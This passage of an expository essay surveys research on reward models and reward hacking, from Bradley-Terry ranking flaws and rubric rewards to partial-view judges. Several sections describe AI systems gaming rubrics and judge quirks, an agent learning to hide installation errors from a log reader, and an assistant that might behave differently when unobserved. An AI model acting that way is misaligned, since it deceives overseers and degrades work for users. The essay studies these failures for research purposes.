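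Ge and colleagues prove that such cases exist for linear reward models, whose scores are weighted sums of features, under a broad class of loss functions. A loss function sets the penalty when the gap between two scores contradicts a judge's choice. The proof applies if some gap gets a smaller penalty than a tie and the loss is either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing as the gap in the wrong direction grows. The Bradley-Terry loss and its common alternatives meet these conditions.

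A model that could give every answer its own score, regardless of the answer's features, wouldn't make this mistake, but it couldn't score an answer that nobody had judged. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible formulas only partly help. For polynomials of any fixed degree, and for simple neural networks of any fixed width with bounded weights, some set of comparisons still produces the mistake. They suspect the same is true of transformers, the networks behind current language models.

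These proofs show that bad cases exist, not that they are common. The polynomial construction needs 4 carefully placed answers for a weighted sum and 112 for a polynomial of degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy note that large groups of people are rarely unanimous, so the problem matters more when the judgments come from a few written principles.

Ge and colleagues first tried penalising the model only for disagreeing with the majority. The model then follows the majority's ranking whenever a linear reward can produce it, but it can still reverse a unanimous preference. They then designed a rule that counts how many other answers each answer beats by majority vote. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the answer with the highest count that a linear reward could still place there without reversing a unanimous preference. The rule runs efficiently, but developers need to know,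 at least approximately, which answer the majority prefers in every pair and which preferences are unanimous.

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and change the data. In the table, Q and P differ by hundreds of points, while S and P differ by one or two, so the disputed comparison between Q and P counts for much more. They prove that a linear reward respects every unanimous preference if at least two voters differ, all differences have the same length, and the differences cover all directions evenly. Developers can easily rescale the differences, but covering all directions may require collecting more data.

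Even then, the reward can go against the majority. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a fault, because a strict majority rule would switch completely from one principle to another when the second principle's share of the vote rose from 49% to 51%. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violated both unanimous and majority preferences less often than Bradley-Terry did on synthetic and real data.

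### Mistaking means for ends

A single judge with consistent preferences can also mislead a reward model. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and choose them to be healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage mistaking a means for an end can do.

Their example has three states, which we can picture as a delivery robot's working day. The robot waits for a parcel, and at each step there is a 1% chance that one arrives and the robot takes it into the lift. The robot loses 1 point for each step it stands in the lift. It can deliver the parcel for 100 points and go back to waiting, or stay in the lift.

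The value of a state is how much more the robot can expect to earn from there than from the waiting room, if it acts as well as possible. The lift has a high value because a delivery comes next. Suppose the learned reward is 97% true reward and 3% value:

| State | True reward per step | Value | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In the lift with a parcel | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
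| Delivering | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

A robot that delivers every parcel spends an average of 100 steps waiting, one in the lift and one delivering. It earns 99 points in 102 steps.

| Policy | True reward per step, on average | Learned reward per step, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver every parcel | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Never take a parcel | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the lift | −1 | 1.94 |

The learned reward therefore favours staying in the lift forever, which is the worst policy possible. With these numbers, about 2% of value in the mixture is enough to cause this. Deliveries are worth far more than standing in the lift, but the robot can make only about one every hundred steps, while it can stand in the lift at every step. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever a system can't reach the real goal often but can linger at a stage on the way to it.

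Comparisons can easily produce a learned reward that mixes reward and value. Suppose a judge prefers a clip in which the robot enters the lift to one in which it keeps waiting, because a delivery will follow. The usual method assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards within it, so it learns a reward for being in the lift itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare only single steps from the same state, and judge them by where they lead, the learned reward is exactly the value. Longer clips give a mixture of the two.

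They cite a 2018 experiment on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there indefinitely. In 2025 they still listed measuring the problem in real environments as future work. They suggest an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on comparisons of professional transcripts, as a possible modern case. A good therapist starts by asking the patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, so the AI might learn to keep asking for one-minute exercises without ever curing anyone.

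### Rewards that choices can't tell apart

A designer can safely reward progress by rewarding only changes in value. The robot would then get a bonus for entering the lift but nothing extra for staying there. In general, the designer can pick any function Φ of the state and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount factor. Over an endless run, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(starting state), whatever the agent does.

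This means people's comparisons of whole runs from the same starting state can't reveal whether the reward includes such bonuses. That doesn't matter, because the bonuses don't change which policy is best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward each kind of data can't reveal, even in unlimited amounts, and which of these changes affect what developers want to do with the reward.

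| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of any clips, with Bradley-Terry errors | Rewards for steps that can't happen |
| Comparisons of whole runs, with Bradley-Terry errors | Rewards for steps the agent can't reach, and bonuses like those above if Φ is equal in all starting states |
| Error-free comparisons of any clips | In some environments, everything except which steps earn more than others and which earn 0 |
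| Complete knowledge of the best policies | Every change that leaves the same actions optimal |

Judges who make errors can be more informative than judges who don't. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people make more mistakes when two clips are close in value, so the error rate shows how strong a preference is. Suppose a job can have a good, fair or bad result. A perfect judge's choices show that good is better than fair and fair is better than bad, but not whether a guaranteed fair result is better than an even chance of a good or bad one. An agent needs to know this to choose between safe and risky actions.

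Uncertainty that is harmless in one environment can also matter in another. Suppose that pressing a lift button takes a robot to the office 90% of the time and to the basement 10% of the time. A reward of 1 for arriving at the office averages 0.9 per press, and so does a reward of 9 for arriving in the basement. Both lead to the same behaviour in this building, so demonstrations there can't distinguish them. In a building where the lift goes to the basement half the time, the first reward averages 0.5 per press and the second 4.5.

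Skalse and colleagues prove that when an action's effects have changed, its average reward under a reward function learned from demonstrations may take any value. Having a person compare clips would settle the lift example, because the person can see where the robot ends up. But such comparisons provide no information about events that were impossible during training and become possible later.

Combining different kinds of data can narrow down the reward. But Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds leave similar aspects of the reward undetermined within a single environment, and they suggest collecting data from several. Their results also assume that people choose in the way the learning method expects. The example of the robot in the lift shows what can happen when people choose differently.

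### Low error, poor policy

A reward model trained on finite data will also make mistakes. Developers usually test it on comparisons they kept out of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics of RLHF, warns that high accuracy on this test doesn't guarantee a good policy. Optimisation pushes a system towards high scores, including those that are high by mistake.

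For example, suppose the true quality of a chatbot's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reward model scores every answer correctly except one useless answer, which it scores at 2. The chatbot gives this answer once in a thousand responses, so it appears in only about 0.2% of randomly chosen pairs, and the reward model ranks at least 99.8% of pairs correctly. But a chatbot that maximises the score will give the useless answer every time. Its regret, the gap between the true quality of its answers and the best possible quality, is as large as it can be.

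Developers reduce this risk by penalising the chatbot for drifting from its original behaviour. Under the standard penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β means a heavier penalty. With β at 1, the chatbot gives the useless answer about 0.4% of the time. With β at 0.1, it does so more than 99% of the time. The reward model's test accuracy is the same in both cases.

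*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench2, a standard benchmark, poorly predicted how much training with that reward model improved a language model. The correlation was even negative. The experiments used another reward model to measure true quality, so they don't directly show what people would prefer. The paper also argues that some errors help training. If so, counting errors is the wrong way to choose a reward model.

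### Asking again

One remedy is to collect new comparisons as the system changes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls old data a major bottleneck, because it comes from other models' answers and may not cover the current model's. After one round of training with a light penalty, the chatbot in the example would give its useless answer almost every time, so a few new comparisons would expose the mistake.

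*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies this idea to hand-written rewards. In each round, people compare runs from a policy that maximises the current reward with runs from a trusted reference policy, and the method uses their comparisons to correct the reward. The method's total regret has a proven upper bound that matches those of earlier methods up to a constant factor. The proof assumes, among other things, that comparing these two policies reveals nearly as much about the unknown reward as comparing the most informative pair would.

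Developers can also train several reward models and distrust any score that differs between them. This catches mistakes that vary between models, but models trained on the same judgments may all make the same mistake. If every judge rewarded standing in the lift for what came next, none of the models would learn that it is only a means. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help. The learning method would need a better account of how people choose, and Marklund and colleagues warn that separating means from ends perfectly may be too difficult.

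New comparisons can also mislead if the system influences the people who make them, as Spizzirri's over-trusted assistant does. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that widespread use of AI can shift the values people later use to judge it. The comparisons would then record the changed preferences accurately, but wouldn't show whether the change was for the better.

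### Doing without a single score

Other methods drop the single score and model preferences between pairs directly. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one that gives each answer a list of numbers. In the simplest version, each answer is an arrow on a clock face, and it beats any answer whose arrow lies less than half a turn clockwise from its own. If three answers have arrows a third of a turn apart, each beats the next in a cycle, and with arrows of the right length the model reproduces the two-in-three preferences exactly.

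The system still has to choose what to say. Nash learning from human feedback treats this choice as a game between two policies and looks for a policy that no other can beat more than half the time. In the cycle, that policy gives A, B and C equally often. In the example with five people, it always gives A, the majority's choice, whereas the Bradley-Terry scores favoured B. Hollender and Kraiczy note that this method is the same as maximal lotteries, a voting rule from 1984.

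*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* has the players move in turn, so the second policy receives the first policy's answer before giving its own. In the cycle, the second policy can always find an answer that two-thirds of people prefer to the first policy's answer.

These methods handle cycles, and Nash learning also follows clear majorities. But they learn from the same judgments as a reward model does. If a judge prefers the clip in which the robot enters the lift, a model of pairwise preferences will record the preference but not the reason for it. The model can also overrate a rare, useless answer, and a policy trained to win the game will then find that answer, just as a policy trained on a score would.

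## What if good behaviour cannot be measured?

A reward model helps a designer who can recognise good behaviour but can't put numbers on it. Sometimes, though, nobody could recognise good behaviour from what the training process records. A hospital can easily say that it wants a medical chatbot to help patients get the right care, but the training process records only the text of the chatbot's answers, not what the patients do next or whether they recover. The designer therefore has to train on a proxy, despite knowing the true reward.

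### A bonus for teachers

Employers have the same problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't cover.

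Both can be right. Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary willingly works 40 hours a week, 20 on material that the tests cover and 20 on everything else. The teacher dislikes working longer hours and dislikes dividing them unevenly, as much as losing this many dollars a week:

(total hours − 40)²/4 + (difference between the two kinds of hours)²/16

The school can infer from test scores how much test preparation the teacher does, so it offers a bonus for each hour of it. It has no measure of the teacher's other lessons. The teacher chooses how many hours to spend on each to maximize the bonus minus the cost of working those hours. Pupils need both kinds of teaching, so we model their benefit as the hours of test preparation multiplied by the hours of other lessons.

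| Bonus per hour of test preparation | Hours of test preparation | Hours of everything else | Benefit to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| $4 | 30 | 14 | 420 |
| $8 | 40 | 8 | 320 |
| $12 | 50 | 2 | 100 |

With the largest bonus, the teacher works 12 hours more than before and the test scores look excellent, but the pupils get a quarter of the original benefit. The teacher spends less time on the other lessons, even though nobody has penalised them, because each hour spent on them could have earned a bonus instead.

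Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly study workers who care only about their total effort, which means dropping the second term of the cost. Even a one-cent bonus then leads the teacher to spend every hour on test preparation. On a fixed salary, such a teacher has no reason to prefer either kind of lesson and can do what the school asks. They conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has good measures of some of the work. More generally, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be on the tasks that compete with it.

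Rewarding a measured task also encourages shortcuts. In 1989, for example, a teacher in South Carolina gave her geography classes the answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

A fixed wage has no direct equivalent in reinforcement learning, because an agent learns nothing from a constant reward. The closest thing is to start with a model that already behaves fairly well and train it lightly. A language model picks up some good habits from human writing before anyone rewards it, much as the teacher starts with 20 hours of unmeasured lessons. Strong training on a partial measure can erode those habits. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that they don't compete for the same person's attention.

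### Rubrics for tasks without an answer key

Verifiable rewards need a mechanical check. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes such checks as exact in mathematics and code but as proxies nearly everywhere else. Nobody can write a test suite for medical advice, because the right advice may depend on something the patient didn't mention, and its results arrive days or years later, if anyone records them. Research judgement is also hard to check, since it can take a decade to find out whether a question was worth asking.

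Rubric rewards extend training to such tasks. For each prompt, a person or (more often) a language model writes a list of criteria and gives each one a weight. A second model, the judge, then decides which criteria an answer meets:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

Unlike a reward model's single score, a rubric score comes with an explanation of where the points came from. Rubric rewards also seem to work, and *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which they brought relative gains of up to 31% over having the judge give an overall rating, measured on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations.

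But a rubric is still a proxy. Several experiments from 2026 show how it can go wrong in the way it adds up points, in the judge, and in the criteria.

### More points, worse answers

Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever, and the rubric has six criteria worth a point each. Three are about urgency: when to go to hospital, which warning signs to look for, and what temperature counts as a fever. Three are about home care: fluids, light clothing, and the right dose of medicine. A short answer covers all of the urgency criteria and none of the home care. A long answer covers everything except when to go to hospital and the medicine dose.

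| Answer | Sum of points | Points if a group counts only when complete |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 3 |
| Long | 4 | 0 |

Under the sum, the long answer scores higher, although it leaves out what the parent most needs to know. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that models learn to exploit this in training. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum. They measured coverage, the score on the kind of rubric used in training, and appropriateness, the score on criteria written by practising doctors and never used in training. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in a mass of text.

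The incentive was visible before any training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Recommending an unnecessary, risky test raised it by 0.3 points, and deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9.

They then kept the criteria and changed one thing at a time:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
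|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of points | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum of points, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, with one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups rewritten, each with a condition that voids it | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shortening the answers hardly helped, so length alone wasn't the problem. Changing how the points combined helped, but even the best version recovered less than two-fifths of the lost appropriateness. The scores for each group are still added together, so in the fever example the long answer could complete the home-care group by including the dose and score the same as the short one, still without saying when to go to hospital.

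The model that scored highest on appropriateness, at 66.3, was trained to imitate written example answers, without any reward. Its coverage was about as good as that achieved with the repaired rubrics. The examples showed qualities that the rubric's points didn't. However, the same kind of training lowered the model's score on a hard science test from 41.1 to 36.0.

A language model, not a doctor, applied the doctors' criteria. But two different judges also preferred the untrained model's medical answers when they compared answers without a rubric, one about two-thirds of the time and the other 94%. The damage wasn't universal, since appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but rose by 16.0 in writing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* leaves open why it rose.

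### Charging for what shouldn't be there

Rubrics mostly list what an answer should contain. In RubricHub, a widely used collection, about 90% of the criteria concern things to include and only 9% concern things to leave out. An answer can therefore include extra material, even if it is wrong, and lose few points.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, borrow a remedy from search engines, which people judge by recall (how much of the relevant material the engine finds) and precision (how much of what it finds is relevant). The usual rubric reward measures only recall. They add a measure of precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct, and take the harmonic mean of the two:

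reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with 80% recall and 20% precision gets an F1 score of 0.32, while one with 50% of each gets 0.5. A simple average would give both answers 0.5.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical prompts. With the usual reward, answers became nearly four times as long, and precision fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. GPT-5.4, an independent judge given no rubric, preferred the trained model to the untrained one only 3.1% of the time. With the new reward, precision rose to 53.2%, answers were about one and a half times their original length, and the trained model won 68.0% of comparisons, but recall was slightly lower, at 32.5% instead of 35.7%.

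This is the largest repair in any of these experiments, and it depends on the formula. When Ryu and colleagues instead added "necessary" and "factually correct" to the rubric as two more criteria, the trained model still won only 4.3% of the time. The other criteria in a long sum can easily outweigh those two, but when precision is a separate factor, no amount of coverage makes up for precision close to zero.

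This fix still depends on a judge model that can tell whether a medical statement is true. If the judge classifies a common error as true, the trained model can include that error and have it counted towards its precision.

### Pleasing the judge

Any judge makes mistakes, and one cheap enough to grade every answer in training probably makes more. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much, grade the model on a separate benchmark. In the medical run with Qwen3-8B, both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the score from GPT-4o mini kept rising to 72%. In science, the score from Sonnet fell about 22 points from its peak.

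A judge that was merely too generous would score answers too high throughout, but it wouldn't make the other judge's score fall. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria such as "well-organized" on every prompt.

Their remedy is to ignore a random part of the rubric at each step, so that no trick earns points every time. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. This slowed the decline, but the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. The best scores during training were about the same either way, so a developer who can afford the stronger judge could get most of the benefit by stopping training at the peak.

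When a model learns the wrong behaviour from a real judge's scores, it is hard to tell which of the judge's quirks caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore gave the judge a known quirk in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added 0.5 to the ordinary rubric score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise, or a certain layout. They could then track the ordinary score and the bonus separately as they trained Qwen3-4B.

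The model learned to exploit the quirk in six of eight runs. On health questions, this began at step 68 for blessings, step 91 for particular words, and step 460 for self-praise. The order matched how often each feature appeared in good answers early in training. A feature that already appears in good answers is rewarded along with them, so it becomes more common before the model has learned anything about the quirk. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so the model took much longer to learn to exploit it.

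The self-praise bonus also did the most harm. Training without a quirk raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus lowered it to 36.1. So one extra preference in the judge can leave a model worse than it started, even if the judge still applies every criterion as before.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs and looks for where hacking begins. It had access to the combined score but not its two parts, and its best version was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors, which examined each step in isolation, missed three of the six cases. The agent doesn't correct the hacking it finds, and the runs had only one added quirk each, whereas a real judge probably has several.

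### A rubric that rewards a made-up answer

The criteria in all of these experiments were mostly sensible. Qin and colleagues tested whether language models write sensible criteria when the honest answer is that nobody can tell.

One of their tasks is to give a single figure for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, using only the documents supplied. The documents contain no trials of prevention, so they support no figure. Claude Sonnet nonetheless wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that there were no trials. An answer that asserted 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest explanation of why the documents give no probability scored 36.

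The benchmark has 169 such tasks. Each has a certificate stating which claims the evidence allows. A model writes a rubric without seeing the certificate, and Claude Opus 5 writes an answer designed to score well on it. Claude Haiku 4.5 grades this answer and a prepared honest one using the rubric, and Opus 5 checks the designed answer against the certificate. The rubric fails if the designed answer breaks the certificate's rules and scores at least as high as the honest one.

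On the 150 tasks that every model attempted, the share of failed rubrics ranged from 8% for Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4 mini. On 45 especially difficult tasks, it ranged from 36% to 98%. A crude rubric that favours decisive answers failed on 64% of these difficult tasks, and the rubrics from seven of the eleven models failed more often than that. Rubrics based on the certificates never failed.

Telling the model to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat. The failure rate on the difficult tasks fell from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5, from 36% to 22% for Opus 5 and from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the last two changes could be due to chance.

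The exact percentages mean little, because they depend on the model that checks the answers. When Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics and answers fixed and changed only the checker, the failure rate was 33% with Opus 5, 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also didn't train a model on these rubrics, so the results show which answers would earn reward, not how quickly a model would find them during training.

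The perfect score of the certificate-based rubrics is only somewhat encouraging, because the people who wrote them already knew that the question had no answer, and why. A designer who knows this for every prompt can write a good rubric, but rubrics are supposed to help with prompts for which nobody has an answer key.

### What a judge with a partial view rewards

The judges in these experiments could read the whole answer, but the judge of an agent that works on a computer for hours may see only a log or a final report. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what training from human comparisons rewards when the judge sees only part of what the agent did.

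In one example, an agent installs software while a person reads the log. The agent can add an instruction that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the software, the person can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and a success is worth 6 points. A failure is worth −4 points if the error is visible and −8 if it isn't, because a hidden error is harder to fix. Not trying is worth 0. A reader who sees a log with no errors thinks there is some probability that the agent hid a failure, and values the run accordingly.

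| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value if the reader suspects a hidden failure with probability 25% | Apparent value with probability 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Doesn't install | 0 | −2 | −6 |

The trusting reader's choices teach the agent to hide errors, which is the worst thing it can do. The reader isn't careless and would condemn the hiding if they saw it. But they judge a log that shows no errors by the average of what they think might have happened, and at 25% that average is better than a visible failure.

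The suspicious reader's choices lead to the right behaviour here, but suspicion can also lead to the wrong behaviour. Suppose a different package prints nothing when it installs correctly. A reader who takes silence to mean the agent skipped the job will prefer a run with pages of detailed messages, so the agent learns to produce messages that nobody wants.

Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways to go wrong, provided that what happened fully determines what the judge sees. A policy's apparent value equals its true value, plus the average amount by which judges overestimate its runs, minus the average amount by which they underestimate them. If the policy that looks best has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the policy that is best, judges must, on average, overestimate its runs more or underestimate them less. The paper calls greater overestimation deceptive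 inflation and smaller underestimation overjustification, meaning that the agent gives up real value to make a better impression.

The proof does not require the agent to intend to deceive anyone. Training raises apparent value, and improving the appearance is one way to do that.

The rubric experiments show something similar with judges that can read everything but miss things. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared a judge from the same family as the training judge with a different, stricter one. The first judge accepted answers that the stricter judge rejected on about a quarter of the doctors' criteria before training and nearly half after.

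One remedy is to model what the judge sees and believes. In four small simulated cases, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the judge's partial view found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the comparisons didn't contain enough information. In the installation example, a successful run produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. No set of comparisons can show how much the reader minds the agent switching them off, so some of the rewards that fit the data still favour doing so.

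The method also requires someone to know what each judge believes about the parts they can't see. If the comparisons contain enough information, small mistakes about these beliefs cause only small mistakes in the reward. The alternatives are to pay for a full inspection of some runs, or to ask the system what it did, which helps only if it answers truthfully.

### Honesty, motives and restraint

Honesty depends on both what a system says and what it has reason to believe, and a judge usually sees only what it says. If there is an answer key, the designer can at least discourage guessing. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. Guessing is then never worse than admitting ignorance, however unsure the model is. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead, guessing scores better on average only when the model is more than 50% sure.

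An answer key works for questions whose answers the designer already has. For other questions, the reward depends on whether the judge finds the answer convincing, as it did with the ivermectin rubric. Even with a key, the reward is for correctness rather than honesty, so a model that states a false belief sincerely loses the same point as one that knowingly states a falsehood.

Motives are even harder to measure, because they aren't part of the run. Suppose one assistant protects a customer's data out of concern for the customer, and another does so because it expects an inspection. If both do the same things throughout training, every reward function will give them the same reward. But the second assistant may behave differently once it is sure that nobody is looking.

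Restraint, or not doing something, happens during the run, but checks on the final result usually miss it. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to replace a leaked access key. The agent mustn't open other services' secrets or print the new key, and before cancelling the old key it has to check every program that uses it. An agent that ignores all three rules can leave the system in the same final state as one that follows them. A penalty that applies only when someone detects a violation doesn't encode the rule, because an agent that breaks the rule undetected loses no reward.

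*Signed RL Environments* proposes to make more of this visible. A separate program, which the agent can't reach, records and cryptographically signs every action, outgoing request, and attempt to open a forbidden file. A checker then tests each requirement against this record, and the agent earns 1 point only if it has met them all. The agent can't make up for reading someone else's secrets by doing the rest of the job well, as it could if the reward were a weighted sum.

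This makes some kinds of restraint measurable, provided a designer can write down the rule and a computer can test it. It can't cover a rule that nobody thought of, or one like "don't pry", because the same file may be relevant on one occasion and private on another.

### Does this limit what AI systems can do?

If training improves mainly what it can measure, systems should be strongest at tasks whose results can be checked exactly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, explain the unevenness of AI abilities by arguing that some mental functions, such as common sense and monitoring one's own thinking, shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. Training on behaviour therefore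 gives little signal about these functions, and current benchmarks largely fail to measure them.

The Remote Labor Index, by contrast, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Most such projects have no answer key, so the lack of an exact reward hasn't prevented rapid progress on open-ended work.

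These figures don't show that the gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks is closing, because it can widen while performance on both improves. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks favour tasks that researchers can specify precisely and grade automatically, and so can overstate or understate what systems do in real use. The evidence for a gap is therefore least reliable where it concerns open-ended tasks.

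Progress on open-ended work has been faster than one would expect given the measurement problem, and the example of the teacher's bonus suggests a reason. The teacher has limited hours, so test preparation displaces other lessons, but a model's skills don't have to compete in this way. A model that learns to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes on programming tasks may do the same when it edits a video or designs a building. Developers can also train models on examples of good work, which may convey more than any list of criteria.

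None of this helps much with qualities that don't show in the finished work. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index see that work much as a client would. They can tell whether an architectural drawing is good, but not whether the agent read files it shouldn't have opened or failed to report a problem it had noticed. Scores for open-ended work can therefore rise without any improvement in honesty or restraint.

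## What do trained systems do with what the reward leaves out?

If a reward ignores honesty or restraint, training might leave those traits unchanged. It could also weaken them, and there is a theoretical reason to expect this whenever an agent can raise its score by being less honest or restrained.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that changes the world little by little to increase a proxy. People care about several features of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. The features compete for limited resources, so beyond a certain point the robot can increase one only by reducing another.

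Suppose delivery robots share a corridor with people on foot. The designer cares about deliveries per hour, x, and about how safe and pleasant the corridor is, y. An empty corridor scores 10, and each delivery per hour lowers the score by one point, so x + y can't exceed 10. A score far below zero means people are getting hurt. The total benefit is 4√x + y, so each extra delivery is worth less than the one before. The proxy counts only deliveries.

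| Deliveries per hour | Corridor score | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 9 | 1 | 13 |
| 25 | −15 | 5 |
| 100 | −90 | −50 |

Rewarding deliveries helps at first. Above four per hour, the benefit falls while the proxy keeps rising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot ever stops making changes, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If the corridor were still above its minimum, the robot could give up a little more of it for another delivery, so it would still be making changes.

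How bad this is depends on two conditions. The first is that the missing feature can fall a long way. If a barrier kept the corridor's score from dropping below 1, the robots would stop at nine deliveries, with the same benefit as at one. The second is that pushing any feature far enough stops being worthwhile, because extra units either add less and less benefit or require larger and larger sacrifices elsewhere. If the benefit were 4x + y, every delivery would add 4 to it and take away 1, so maximising deliveries would be the right policy. When the second condition holds, a low enough minimum for the missing feature can let the benefit fall below any level you name.

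Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content, and the well-being of the community. Optimising a proxy that included any two of these eventually left the total lower than at the start.

The proof applies to every incomplete proxy, but it also suggests a remedy. Near the starting point, a higher proxy score means a higher benefit if the proxy covers the features people currently care about most and the robot doesn't waste resources. In the corridor, this holds up to four deliveries per hour. At that point, another delivery takes away as much benefit as it adds, and the designer has to change the proxy or stop the robot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore recommend treating reward design as a continuing process.

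### Is any proxy safe to maximise?

A designer might instead look for a proxy that never needs changing. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if increasing its value can never reduce the true value. They illustrate this with a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point.

Suppose the designer rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is safe, because cleaning more rooms never earns less. Rewarding only the attic isn't safe, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning both of the other rooms.

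Even the first proxy fails once the robot can act at random:

| Policy | True value | Value if only the attic and bedroom count |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the kitchen and nothing else | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin, and clean the attic on heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The proxy favours the robot that does half as much cleaning.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same value. This is again because value is linear in the occupancy measure. If the two reward functions rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small change in behaviour raises the proxy value and lowers the true value. That change is possible from any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, since such a policy can be adjusted slightly in any direction.

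The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that are close to optimal, so the problem doesn't come only from bad policies that training would never produce. It stops holding if the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, because some useful, unhackable proxy then always exists.

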